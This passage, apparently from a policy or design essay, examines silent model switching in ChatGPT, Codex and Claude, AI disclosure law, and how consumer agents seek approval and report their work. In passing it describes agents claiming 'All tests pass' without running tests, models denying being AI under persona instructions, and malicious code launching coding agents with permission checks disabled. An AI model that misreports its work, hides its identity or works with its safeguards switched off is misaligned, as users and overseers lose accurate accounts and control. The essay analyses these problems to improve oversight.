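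OpenAI had told the public about the plan, but it didn't tell users when it sent their messages to a different model. A reasonable argument for not telling them, though OpenAI's statements don't make it, is that a person in distress might read a notice as a judgment about their state of mind. But a novelist writing a funeral scene would have wanted to know, and could have explained that it was fiction. A small label with the model's name would have shown the novelist that the model had changed, without commenting on any user's state of mind.

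On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did and answered faster. Users still had to ask which model was active.

### Usage limits, budgets and retired models

On 18 March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller model would not appear in the model menu, so a Plus subscriber could get answers from a model they couldn't have selected. OpenAI's release notes explained this but don't mention any message in the chat when the switch happens.

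OpenAI had already handled model changes better in Codex, its coding agent, which from late 2025 offered to switch users to a smaller model once they had used 90 per cent of a five-hour allowance. Because the offer came before the limit, a programmer with one hard bug left could decline and spend the last 10 per cent on it.

A company's administrators may save money by choosing a setting that gives employees weaker answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that administrators on flexible pricing can make the Auto setting use Thinking mini for reasoning, which consumes no credits. Employees can still select full GPT-5.5 Thinking manually if their workspace has it, but they would need to know that Auto no longer uses it. However, if an administrator removes GPT-5.5 altogether, new messages in an existing chat fail and the employee sees "Access denied".

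Retiring a model is usually less disruptive, because the replacement tends to be newer. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, old conversations continued on each model's successor. But a replacement can also be smaller. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports that, from 14 September, requests for the Chinese AI company's V4 Pro model would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash until a new Pro arrived, with no date given. DeepSeek charged Flash's lower price and said V4.1 Flash did better on the company's own tests.

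That notice was for developers. An agent built on V4 Pro would have changed models without any change to its code, and its users would have found out only if the developer told them.

### Suspected hacking in Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. When this switching began, only an early test version of the command-line program displayed a notice about it, and OpenAI said the other versions would do so within days.

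Some users worked out for themselves that the model had changed. *Ask HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, includes a log entry from 12 February that lists GPT-5.2 as the model for a response, although the user had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one poster complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted a message in which OpenAI said it still planned to add notices throughout Codex.

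This case clearly meets the test for a notice. OpenAI at first checked accounts rather than individual requests, so a developer whose work had once looked suspicious might also get the weaker model for harmless work. They could regain the stronger one by verifying their identity on a web page, but they had no reason to visit that page if they didn't know about the switch. Customers using OpenAI's programming interface could also lose access to the model, but their software received an error code.

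For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed Codex to tell the user before switching models. Codex shows a message that a request needs additional safety checks, and the user can wait or retry with Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says it "will not silently switch models through this control". This is a good pattern for consumer agents, which can often wait. For example, an agent drafting an email overnight doesn't need a faster model if the user won't review the draft until morning.

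### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Claude Opus 4.8 would answer any request that a classifier flagged. Anthropic promised that users would "be informed whenever this occurs" and expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's 319-page system card describing another safeguard that would "not be visible to the user". For people building the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

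The covert limits on Claude Fable 5 infuriated researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called them "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). An engineer given a deliberately poor design could have lost days trying to make it work instead of switching to another model, as they would have after a refusal.

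Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* includes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said this let it ship quickly with few false alarms. It called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week.

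Notices do carry a security risk, since an attacker can learn from each one that an attempt has failed. But Anthropic was already showing them for biology and cyberattacks, where attackers have at least as much reason to probe. The secrecy seems to have done more to speed up the launch than to improve safety.

A label with the model's name would not have revealed the original safeguard, because Fable 5 was still answering. A company that promises to tell users when it switches models should also tell them about anything it does to weaken the model they are using.

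Anthropic's current practice is much more open. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice when the model switches and a label on the response. They can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Two of the details would cause trouble in a consumer agent, though:

- The checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and material from connected apps. An email from a toxicology laboratory could set one off even if the user had only asked for a summary of the morning's post.
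- After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. In an agent with one endless thread and no model menu, the same rule could leave someone on the weaker model indefinitely.

False alarms have been common enough to affect ordinary users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that a stricter cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless coding work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests, and said that people asking about lab results or symptoms should see far fewer of them. Until then, someone asking about a worrying blood test was quite likely to get the second-best model. Had they known, they might have reworded the question or rung the doctor sooner.

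The notice also helps explain the bill. Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer, and for biology requests it charges for the blocked attempt even if Fable 5 wrote nothing. Anthropic says the charge for blocked attempts is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that false alarms are rarest in the categories where it applies, but users can still be charged twice for a harmless question.

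### Who gains from a silent switch

The company that runs an agent pays for the computation and decides, out of the user's sight, how much each request gets. Its incentives depend on how it earns money. A subscription brings in the same amount each month, so the company keeps more of it when it sends requests to a smaller model. A company that charges by use earns more from long reasoning and expensive models, so it has a reason to use both more than necessary. It could also commit fraud by charging for the expensive model while running the cheap one. For a company funded by advertising, computation is purely a cost, and answers only have to be good enough to keep people coming back.

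Mahmood's model of retries showed how a provider and a user can prefer different models even when neither is acting in bad faith. Many users still assume bad faith. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, one poster called the removal of GPT-5.3-Codex from subscriptions "a pricing rug pull" because the model remained available to customers who pay by use.

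Bad answers lose a provider subscribers only if people notice them, as in Mahmood's model, and a user might not discover for a year that the agent missed a clause in a lease. Cost savings also don't explain some of the switches well. In September 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive messages from ordinary chat models to reasoning models, which generally use more computation.

It would help to separate the two motives if we knew whether weaker models answer more often when the servers are busy. If they do, and the mix of requests hasn't changed, then cost or capacity is driving the choice. Prices are also evidence, though weak. DeepSeek charged users less when it substituted Flash, while a ChatGPT subscriber on the fallback model pays the usual fee. But without the fallback, that subscriber may have had no reasoning model at all until the limit reset.

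The best evidence would come from an experiment that only the provider can run. The provider could send a random sample of requests to both models, have experts grade the answers, and count the errors that users had accepted without complaint. If the cheaper model made many more of these errors and the company kept using it, the threat of cancellations wasn't protecting users. OpenAI and Anthropic have given rough figures for how often their safety rules apply, but those figures don't show how many errors users accept from each model.

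### What outsiders can establish

In *Three possible bugs*, a ChatGPT subscriber reports choosing Pro and apparently getting GPT-5.5 mini. The subscriber may be right, but a disappointing answer is poor evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen model fails 10 per cent of a certain kind of task, the fallback fails 40 per cent, and the fallback answers 5 per cent of requests. After one failure, the chance that the fallback was responsible is

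*(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 17 per cent.*

Five times out of six, the model that the user picked simply got it wrong.

Someone could send the same fifty questions every week and notice when the answers change in style, speed or accuracy. But they couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the change came from a new instruction, a lower effort level or an update under the same name. These tests also miss most safety rules, which apply only to certain messages. Arithmetic questions, for example, wouldn't reveal a rule for messages about grief.

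Technical records are stronger evidence. The Codex log showed a different model from the one the user had selected, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to record a weaker model than the one that ran. A log that matches the selection proves less, because the provider wrote it. Outsiders can show that a product has changed, and occasionally that its records contradict the user's selection, but they can't confirm that the selected model produced a particular answer without inspecting the provider's servers.

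Most people have no log to inspect, and some, like the Android subscriber don_tshop_adopt, can't even see a model's name.

### Four forms of notice

A label on every answer gives users a complete record of which model wrote each one, without interrupting them. This suits a novelist who cares about one model's voice, as long as people notice the label, which only testing can show. Labels work less well for agents. An agent handling a refund may make twenty calls to three different models, and a label on its last message would name only the model that wrote that message. The label should also include the effort level, since effort can be cut without changing the model's name.

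Companies could instead notify users only when they get something worse, which would demand less of their attention, but the company would then have to decide what counts as worse. OpenAI presumably regarded the move from GPT-4o to a reasoning model as an improvement for people in distress, and many of those users disagreed. It would be safer for companies to tell users whenever they don't get a model or effort level they explicitly chose, and to rely on their own judgement only when the user made no choice.

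A log that users can read later is the natural choice for overnight work. Of the four forms of notice, only a log helps with faults discovered after the fact, because the company can go back and mark the affected tasks. But it comes too late to stop the agent from sending a bad email.

For a consumer agent, I would combine the log with a line on the approval card that names no models. For example, the card could say, "You've reached this week's limit, so a simpler model wrote this draft. Send it now, or have it redone on Monday?" The user then learns why the model changed and can choose what to do before the draft is sent.

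The fourth form, an answer when asked, is the easiest to provide and the weakest, because it helps only people who already suspect a switch. Asking might not have helped even them with ChatGPT's safety routing in 2025, which switched models for one message at a time. The question "Which model are you?" was a new message, so it might have gone back to the usual model. The reply could then correctly name that model without identifying the one that wrote the answer the user was worried about.

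### Why a model's own answer is fragile

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a simpler question by asking six models in text whether they were AI or human. They combined 20 phrasings of the question with 35 sets of background instructions and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. Another model graded the replies, and people checked a sample of the grades.

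With ordinary instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models nearly always said they were AI. Giving them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, lowered the rate to below 50 per cent for most of them. When the instructions told them not to say they were AI, every model said it was AI in fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" raised the rate, but it stayed below 25 per cent.

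The study covered single questions in English, and several of the models, including GPT-4o, were already old. Newer models do better when asked directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 admitted to being an AI in 99 per cent of tests in which it played a human professional. The figure was 59 per cent in a harder set of tests, with stricter instructions and users who asked indirectly, for example by trying to arrange a meeting in person.

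None of these tests covered whether a model can correctly say which model it is, which is probably harder. The true answer to "Are you an AI?" is always the same, so developers can train a model to give it. But a model cannot reliably detect its own version. It can repeat a name from its training or from the product's instructions, and if nobody updates those instructions after a switch, it will give the old name. Consumer agents also tend to have a name and a personality, and in the study a persona alone made honest answers much rarer. The application itself should therefore display the model's name, taking it from the system that handled the request.

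### What the law requires

EU and US rules mainly address whether people know they are talking to AI. Gausen and colleagues note that even on this point, the rules give little guidance on what counts as reliable disclosure in a live conversation.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that people learn by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI. This doesn't apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, as it probably is to anyone who opens ChatGPT. It is less obvious to a hotel clerk who receives an agent's email, but it is uncertain how far the article protects the clerk. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to name the model. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those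 models, but not to those companies' customers.

EU consumer law is more relevant to which model people get. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive covers digital services that people receive over a period of time. A company may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it as agreed only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company generally has to give advance notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel does not apply if the company lets people keep the old version at no extra cost.

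Withdrawing a popular model from a paid plan could plausibly fall under Article 19. The article is less likely to cover a switch to a fallback model for a single message, particularly if the contract already describes such switches. The EU's separate ban on misleading commercial practices might apply to a company that advertises one model and routinely supplies another.

Several US states have rules about disclosing AI. Since 2019, California's BOT Act has prohibited deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, another California law has required companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person might think they were human. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. These laws, too, cover whether a system is AI and don't require anyone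 to name the model.

The nearest federal rule is the general ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It covers claims and omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company's legal risk therefore depends largely on what it has told people. Anthropic has promised a notice when Fable 5 falls back, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked, so either could face a claim if its statement proved false. A company whose consumer agent has no model menu and never mentions a model makes fewer promises it could be accused of breaking.

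## Deciding when the agent must ask first

An agent can tell its user which model wrote a refund request and still send the request to the wrong shop, so the user needs a chance to stop it first. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK* argues that what a dot may see and do matters more than how clever it is, because it can watch email and draft messages while its user is away.

For most people this seems right. A better model or more effort makes a mistake less likely, but an approval request can stop the mistake before it takes effect. Approval requests also involve decisions people already understand. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* separates letting an agent find a cheaper internet deal from letting it sign up with a new provider, a distinction people can make without knowing what a model is.

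The case is weaker for conversation and writing, where there is little to approve, and the anger over GPT-4o came from people who used ChatGPT mainly for those purposes. Approval requests also don't protect users from bad advice. If an agent misses a clause in a lease and reports that the lease is fine, it hasn't taken any action that would trigger a request, and the user signs the lease themselves.

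A more basic objection is that people who don't know how an agent works can't judge what it asks. The software founder katsudo, in *Before an AI agent acts, show me what it can change*, finds "Allow this action" hard to answer without seeing what the action does. The difficulty depends on the request. Most people can't judge a request to run a script or grant "read and write access", but they can judge whether to pay $640 for a permit. A request can also look right but contain a mistake, as when an agent asks to send a polite email to the right shop about the wrong order. Users need to see the order number to catch that, however much they know about AI.

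### Four groups of actions

Designers can list everything the agent's tools can do, then rate each action by how much harm a mistake could cause, whether the user could undo the action, and who else it affects. They use these ratings to sort the actions into four groups: those the agent takes without asking, those it takes and then reports, those it must ask about first, and those it never takes. Here is how that might look for the family's cancelled holiday.

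| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Who else it affects | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the mailbox for bookings | Low | Nothing to reverse | Nobody | Act |
| Draft an email to the hotel | Low | Yes | Nobody | Act |
| Archive the tour company's newsletters | Low | Yes | Nobody | Act and report |
| Ask the hotel for a refund | Medium | No | The hotel | Ask |
| Accept a voucher instead of money | High | Rarely | The family | Ask |
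| Pay a cancellation fee | High | Rarely | The family | Ask every time |
| Delete the booking emails for good | High | No | The family | Ask every time |
| Give anyone the password to the bank account | Severe | No | Anyone who shares the account | Never |

Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) argues that reversibility should decide whether an agent asks first. Reversibility is the easiest of the three ratings to apply, but it isn't enough. Nobody can unsend an email, but a thank-you note to the hotel needs less caution than a threat to sue. A meeting invitation is easy to cancel, but by then a dozen people may have rearranged their day.

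The rating also has to cover the whole batch of actions. Archiving everything older than February could hide a bill, even though archiving one newsletter is trivial. OpenClaw should have asked before each command to delete Summer Yue's email in bulk, even if deleting any single message hardly mattered.

Some companies already publish schemes like this. Waveguide's *Approvals & policies*, the manual for a marketing agent, describes four tiers of actions. The agent can read campaign figures freely and save drafts with only a log entry. It needs an approval or a standing policy to send an email or change a budget, and a person must always approve payments and deletions. Waveguide enforces the tiers outside the model, so a model error can't bypass them.

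A simpler rule is easier to remember but produces more approval requests. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's Work agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected tool, so it needs approval even to accept a calendar invitation.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked out when software should interrupt people. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's prototype, LookOut, read an email and estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. It did nothing if the chance was low, asked the user if it was in between, and filled in an appointment if it was high. The cut-off points depended on how bad it would be to act wrongly, fail to help or interrupt the user.

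For an agent, the same reasoning leads to a simple test. Asking is worth it when

*q · k · L > c*

where *q* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *k* is the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. The *k* is an addition to Horvitz's reasoning, and it matters because people can approve a mistake without seeing it.

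Horvitz also advised software to do less when it is unsure, but to do it correctly. An agent that can't tell which of four refunds the user means can leave a draft in the mailbox. A wrong draft does no harm, so the agent doesn't have to ask before writing it.

A year later, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a job doesn't need the same level of automation throughout. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent can search and sort on its own but ask the user before it sends anything.

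Their ten-level scale for decisions and actions includes both of the middle groups in the table. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then has to tell them. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time, so it can act without the agreement of someone who is asleep. That design is still tempting for a consumer agent, which could say, "I'll send this in ten minutes unless you stop me." The sample payment card on Anthropic's product page for Duet also has a time limit, of eight minutes, but the request expires when the time runs out, so presumably no money moves if the user does nothing.

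### What Duet, dots and Muse ask about

Anthropic sets most of Duet's rules itself. According to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026), Duet asks before actions such as sending potentially sensitive messages, making payments or deleting information. It needs approval for every payment and every new account. Duet may not access someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. Background routines follow the same rules.

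Duet's instructions also forbid it to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, and government identification numbers, even when the user asks it to. It needs the user's explicit consent to share health or financial details, but an instruction to send them counts as consent. A classifier checks outgoing messages for such details, though Anthropic admits it may miss some and flag harmless messages.

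Anthropic's launch post says that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", so a user could reasonably expect to approve every email. But under the rules Pogorelec describes, Duet might send a routine email without asking, because it may not count as "potentially sensitive".

OpenAI leaves more of this decision to the user, whose Custom Rules add to the company's own check on a dot's actions. This suits people with unusual needs, such as a landlord who wants a dot to answer tenants about repairs but never about rent. But the landlord has to think of the rule before the dot writes to a tenant about rent, and new users are the least likely to foresee such problems.

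A single approval can also cover more than the user realises. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Someone who approves a sign-in to check one order may leave the dot signed in to their shop account for weeks.

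Muse's rules are harder to establish. Eli Tan found that it checked before buying anything, but it is unclear whether it also asks before sending an email. Radochia wouldn't yet trust it to complete a booking, and instead used it to find hotels and open their reservation pages. Leaving the booking to the user is a good alternative to an approval request, because the hotel's own page shows the price and cancellation terms, and the agent never needs permission to pay.

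Even one company can ban an action in one version of its rules and allow it with permission in another. One version of Anthropic's guide to its Chrome extension bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Another version of Anthropic's rules allows permanent deletion with explicit permission. Duet can do all three if the user approves.

Companies may also relax their rules as agents work more independently. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it blocked bank transfers and used a "Watch Mode" that required users to watch the screen during sensitive tasks such as sending email, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. Having to watch the screen wouldn't suit a dot, because people use dots so that they can do something else.

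### Who decides when to ask

Some of these rules need no judgement, such as showing a card every time software recognises a payment. Others require judging whether a message is "potentially sensitive", or whether an action matches what the user meant. In Duet, software makes these judgements. Anthropic says it built Duet to decide "when to check with you first", and that the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode approves Duet's actions.

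Duet's users have therefore delegated the task and, in large part, the decision about when to consult them. The threshold for asking becomes another hidden setting, like effort. A user who gets three requests a day can't tell from them whether the agent took three risky steps or thirty. They would have to check a record of what it did without asking.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent found. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the user asks for a reply about "the refund" and the agent picks the wrong one of four refunds, the reply may look to the classifier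 like what the user asked for.

The classifier runs a quick filter on each action, then a slower check that uses reasoning on any action the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and on cases where Claude had tried to go further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
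| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. For someone whose agent takes 60 actions a day, it would cut false alarms from about five a day to one every four days. That may well be the right trade-off, but Anthropic made it for everyone who uses this mode. The 17 per cent figure is also rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

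In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it could take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. An agent seeking a holiday refund could make the same mistake by treating "get our money back" as permission to accept 60 per cent of it. Such errors may be more common with consumer agents because people give them vague instructions, although rates measured on programming commands may not apply to emails and bookings.

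Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. It designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off permission requests. Yet Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Even programmers, who can read the commands they approve, now have to choose Manual mode to approve most actions themselves.

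### Approval by habit

Companies have moved away from constant permission requests because people stop reading them. Anthropic says Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company said in its account of Duet's rules that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Cursor, which makes a coding agent, gives the same reason for its own classifier.

The 93 per cent acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because it could also mean that the agent is good. If 99 out of 100 actions are fine, a perfectly attentive user should accept 99 per cent of them. To tell the two explanations apart, a company would need to know what share of the bad actions people refuse.

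In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, a figure Digital Applied cited to argue against agents asking too often. But Firefox users clicked through only 33 per cent of the same kind of warning, and Chrome users clicked through 23 per cent of warnings about malicious software.

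People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt suggested several reasons for the gap between the browsers, including that Firefox remembered the exceptions people made and so repeated its warnings less often. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review that found attention faded after two or three exposures. A pointless request therefore takes up people's time and makes them less likely to read the next one.

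Tired users can also turn off permission requests. Many programmers had set rules that let Claude Code run any command, and Anthropic now suspends the broadest of these rules when someone enters auto mode. Attackers can turn off the requests too. In August 2025, malicious code in the programming tool Nx started three coding agents with their permission checks disabled and used them to search for valuable files.

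### Sixty actions a day

Asking the user less often can stop more mistakes. In an invented example, an agent takes 60 actions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which makes 18 mistakes in 30 days. Half of those mistakes are among the six riskiest actions each day. A user who answers 60 requests a day catches 30 per cent of the mistakes among them, while one who answers six catches 80 per cent. At 10 seconds per request, asking about every action takes the user 10 minutes a day and stops about five mistakes in 30 days, while asking about only the riskiest six takes one minute a day and stops about seven.

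| Design | Time per day | Mistakes shown to the user in 30 days | Share caught | Mistakes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask every time | 10 minutes | 18 | 30% | 5.4 |
| Ask about the riskiest six | 1 minute | 9 | 80% | 7.2 |

The second design stops a third more mistakes in a tenth of the time, but this result depends on assumed catch rates. The riskiest six account for half of the mistakes, so the second design stops more mistakes only if users catch more than twice as large a share of the mistakes they see as they would under the first.

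| Share caught when asked every time | Mistakes stopped | Share the six-request design must catch to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.6 | 40% |
| 30% | 5.4 | 60% |
| 40% | 7.2 | 80% |
| 50% | 9.0 | 100% |
| 60% | 10.8 | Impossible |

If attentive users caught 45 per cent of mistakes when asked every time, they would stop 8.1, more than with the six-request design. Above 50 per cent, the six-request design would stop fewer mistakes even if users caught every one they saw. It also does worse if the software is bad at picking risky actions. If the six requests included only 30 per cent of the mistakes, users would stop about 4.3, fewer than if they were asked every time.

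At a 60 per cent catch rate, asking every time stops 3.6 more mistakes a month than the six-request design does at 80 per cent, but it takes four and a half more hours. That is 75 minutes for each additional mistake stopped, which is worth spending if the mistakes are wrong payments, but probably not if they are badly worded emails.

The test adapted from Horvitz leads to a similar conclusion for a single request. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, a 10-second request costs about 5.6 cents. When the agent asks about everything, an average request is worth making only if a mistake would cost more than about $19. For the six riskiest actions, where 5 per cent are mistaken and users catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, that threshold falls to about $1.40.

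Neither design is enough alone, since each lets more than half of the mistakes through. A classifier could check the other 54 actions a day, roughly as Duet's does. If it stopped half of the nine mistakes among them, the total stopped would rise from 7.2 to 11.7, and the user would spend extra time only on false alarms. The remaining six or so mistakes would still take effect, and the user would have to find and undo them.

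The calculation also leaves out the delay while the agent waits for an answer. An agent that needs an answer at two in the morning has to wake the user or pause that part of the task. It can work on other parts and save its questions for the morning, but this causes a problem if the user can only give one answer to all of them. On WhatsApp, the business agent Swan lists everything that awaits approval, and the user's reply applies to the whole list. If five emails are fine and the sixth is wrong, the user has to reject all six or send the wrong one. An agent can avoid this by letting the user answer each saved question separately.

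An agent can also ask less often if the user approves a plan at the start. In one mode of Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude proposes a plan and then works within it, checking with the user again only before sensitive steps or changes to the plan. This works well when the steps are predictable, but less well for a refund, where the most important facts, such as how much the hotel will pay back, turn up only after the work has begun.

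### What a good request contains

In a good request, the agent explains what it will do, to whom and for how much, why it wants to do it, and what the user can't undo. For the holiday, the request could read: "Email the hotel to accept a refund of €420 out of the €600 you paid? Its terms let it keep one night's charge. If you accept, you probably can't claim the rest later." The full email, a link to the hotel's terms, and buttons to send the email, change it or refuse would appear below.

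The amount should appear as "€420 of €600", because "€420" alone looks like good news and gives the user no reason to stop and think. The link to the terms lets users check the agent's reason without searching the mailbox. This partly answers the objection that they can't judge the agent's work, because they can read the sentence it relied on even if they don't know how it reached its conclusion.

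Duet's permission requests show the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. The refusal button on the permit card reads "Not now", which could mean "ask me tomorrow" or "never". A separate "Don't do this" button would make it clear that the agent should not ask again.

The request should also point out anything the agent has added. In Anthropic's example of the slide deck for an investor, Duet's draft includes a link to the company's data room, a collection of confidential documents that the user hadn't mentioned in that instruction. Duet mentions the link before asking whether to send the message. But a busy user could easily overlook such a link in a long email, so the card should list it separately: "Also gives the investor access to 25 documents."

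When an agent asks for access, it should state what the access is for and when it will end. "Sign in to the airline's website" would be clearer as "Sign in to check your refund, and sign out when finished". If the agent wants to stay signed in for a week, it should ask for that and explain why.

Finally, users need to be able to tell whether a request is genuine. Duet shows its approval card outside the model, so text the agent reads in an email or on a web page can't answer the card. But Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate Duet's password forms. The more often an agent asks for passwords, the more natural a fake form will look. This is another reason to keep requests rare and always show them in the same place.

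## Showing what the agent does and letting users stop or undo it

In the earlier example of an agent that takes 60 actions a day, about six mistakes a month got past both the user and the classifier. The user can find these mistakes only if the app shows what the agent did, and can limit the damage only if there is still a way to stop or undo the agent's actions.

An app can show the actions the agent took, a summary of its reasoning, and the sources it used. Suppose the holiday agent accepted €420 from the hotel when the hotel owed the family the full €600.

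| What the app shows | What the user can detect | What it can conceal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions: "Read 4 emails, opened the hotel's terms, sent 1 email" | An email to the wrong hotel, or a step nobody asked for | Why the agent accepted €420, and the fifth email it never opened |
| Reasoning: "The terms let the hotel keep one night's charge" | A false assumption, such as the wrong booking | Anything the summary leaves out |
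| Sources: a link to the hotel's terms | An outdated page, or terms for another kind of room | A misreading of the right page, or a better source the agent missed |

The list of actions is the easiest to trust, as long as the app builds it from what the tools returned and not from what the model wrote. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people using Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the shopping cart contained only two.

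An agent's reasoning is harder to check than its actions. The text a model writes while reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and a summary leaves out most of that text.

### From a progress line to a full log

The shortest display is a progress line, such as "Checking the hotel's terms". It shows that the agent is still working and roughly what it is doing, but it disappears when the next step begins.

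An expandable activity record keeps a short entry for each step or task, and the user can open an entry for details. OpenAI says that several agents can work in parallel in GPT-6 Pro and that users can open each completed task to see what the agent did. Grouping entries by task makes them easier to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. A family could then review "Hotel refund" as one item instead of nine separate searches and drafts.

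Some products also show the agent's work live. Muse can shop and send emails, as Bell reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (2026), and users can watch it browse in a small window. But a live view can be hard to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. A live window helps users take over a booking page, but they may still miss a pre-ticked insurance box that is on screen for only a second.

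A full log records every tool call with its input and result. It is the best display for investigating a fault, but almost nobody will read it for any other reason. Most people will read the final report, such as Duet's morning brief, in which the model describes its own work.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions are harmless, since users don't want to hear about every file the agent opened.

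Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. One agent reported "All tests pass", although it had searched the test files without running them. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no action in the log to support 63 of them (64 per cent). This isn't the overall rate, because they drew the sample from claims that simple matching couldn't settle.

The steps in the agent's report matched the log when it had followed its plan, but the further it had strayed, the more the report resembled the original plan. For example, an agent that planned to contact three companies but gave up on the tour operator's broken website might still report that it had contacted all three.

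A consumer agent can reduce this risk without showing users a log. Each claim in the agent's report should link to its evidence, so clicking "The hotel agreed to refund €420" would open the hotel's email. If the software can't find such an email, it should mark the claim as unconfirmed.

### Claude Code and the missing file names

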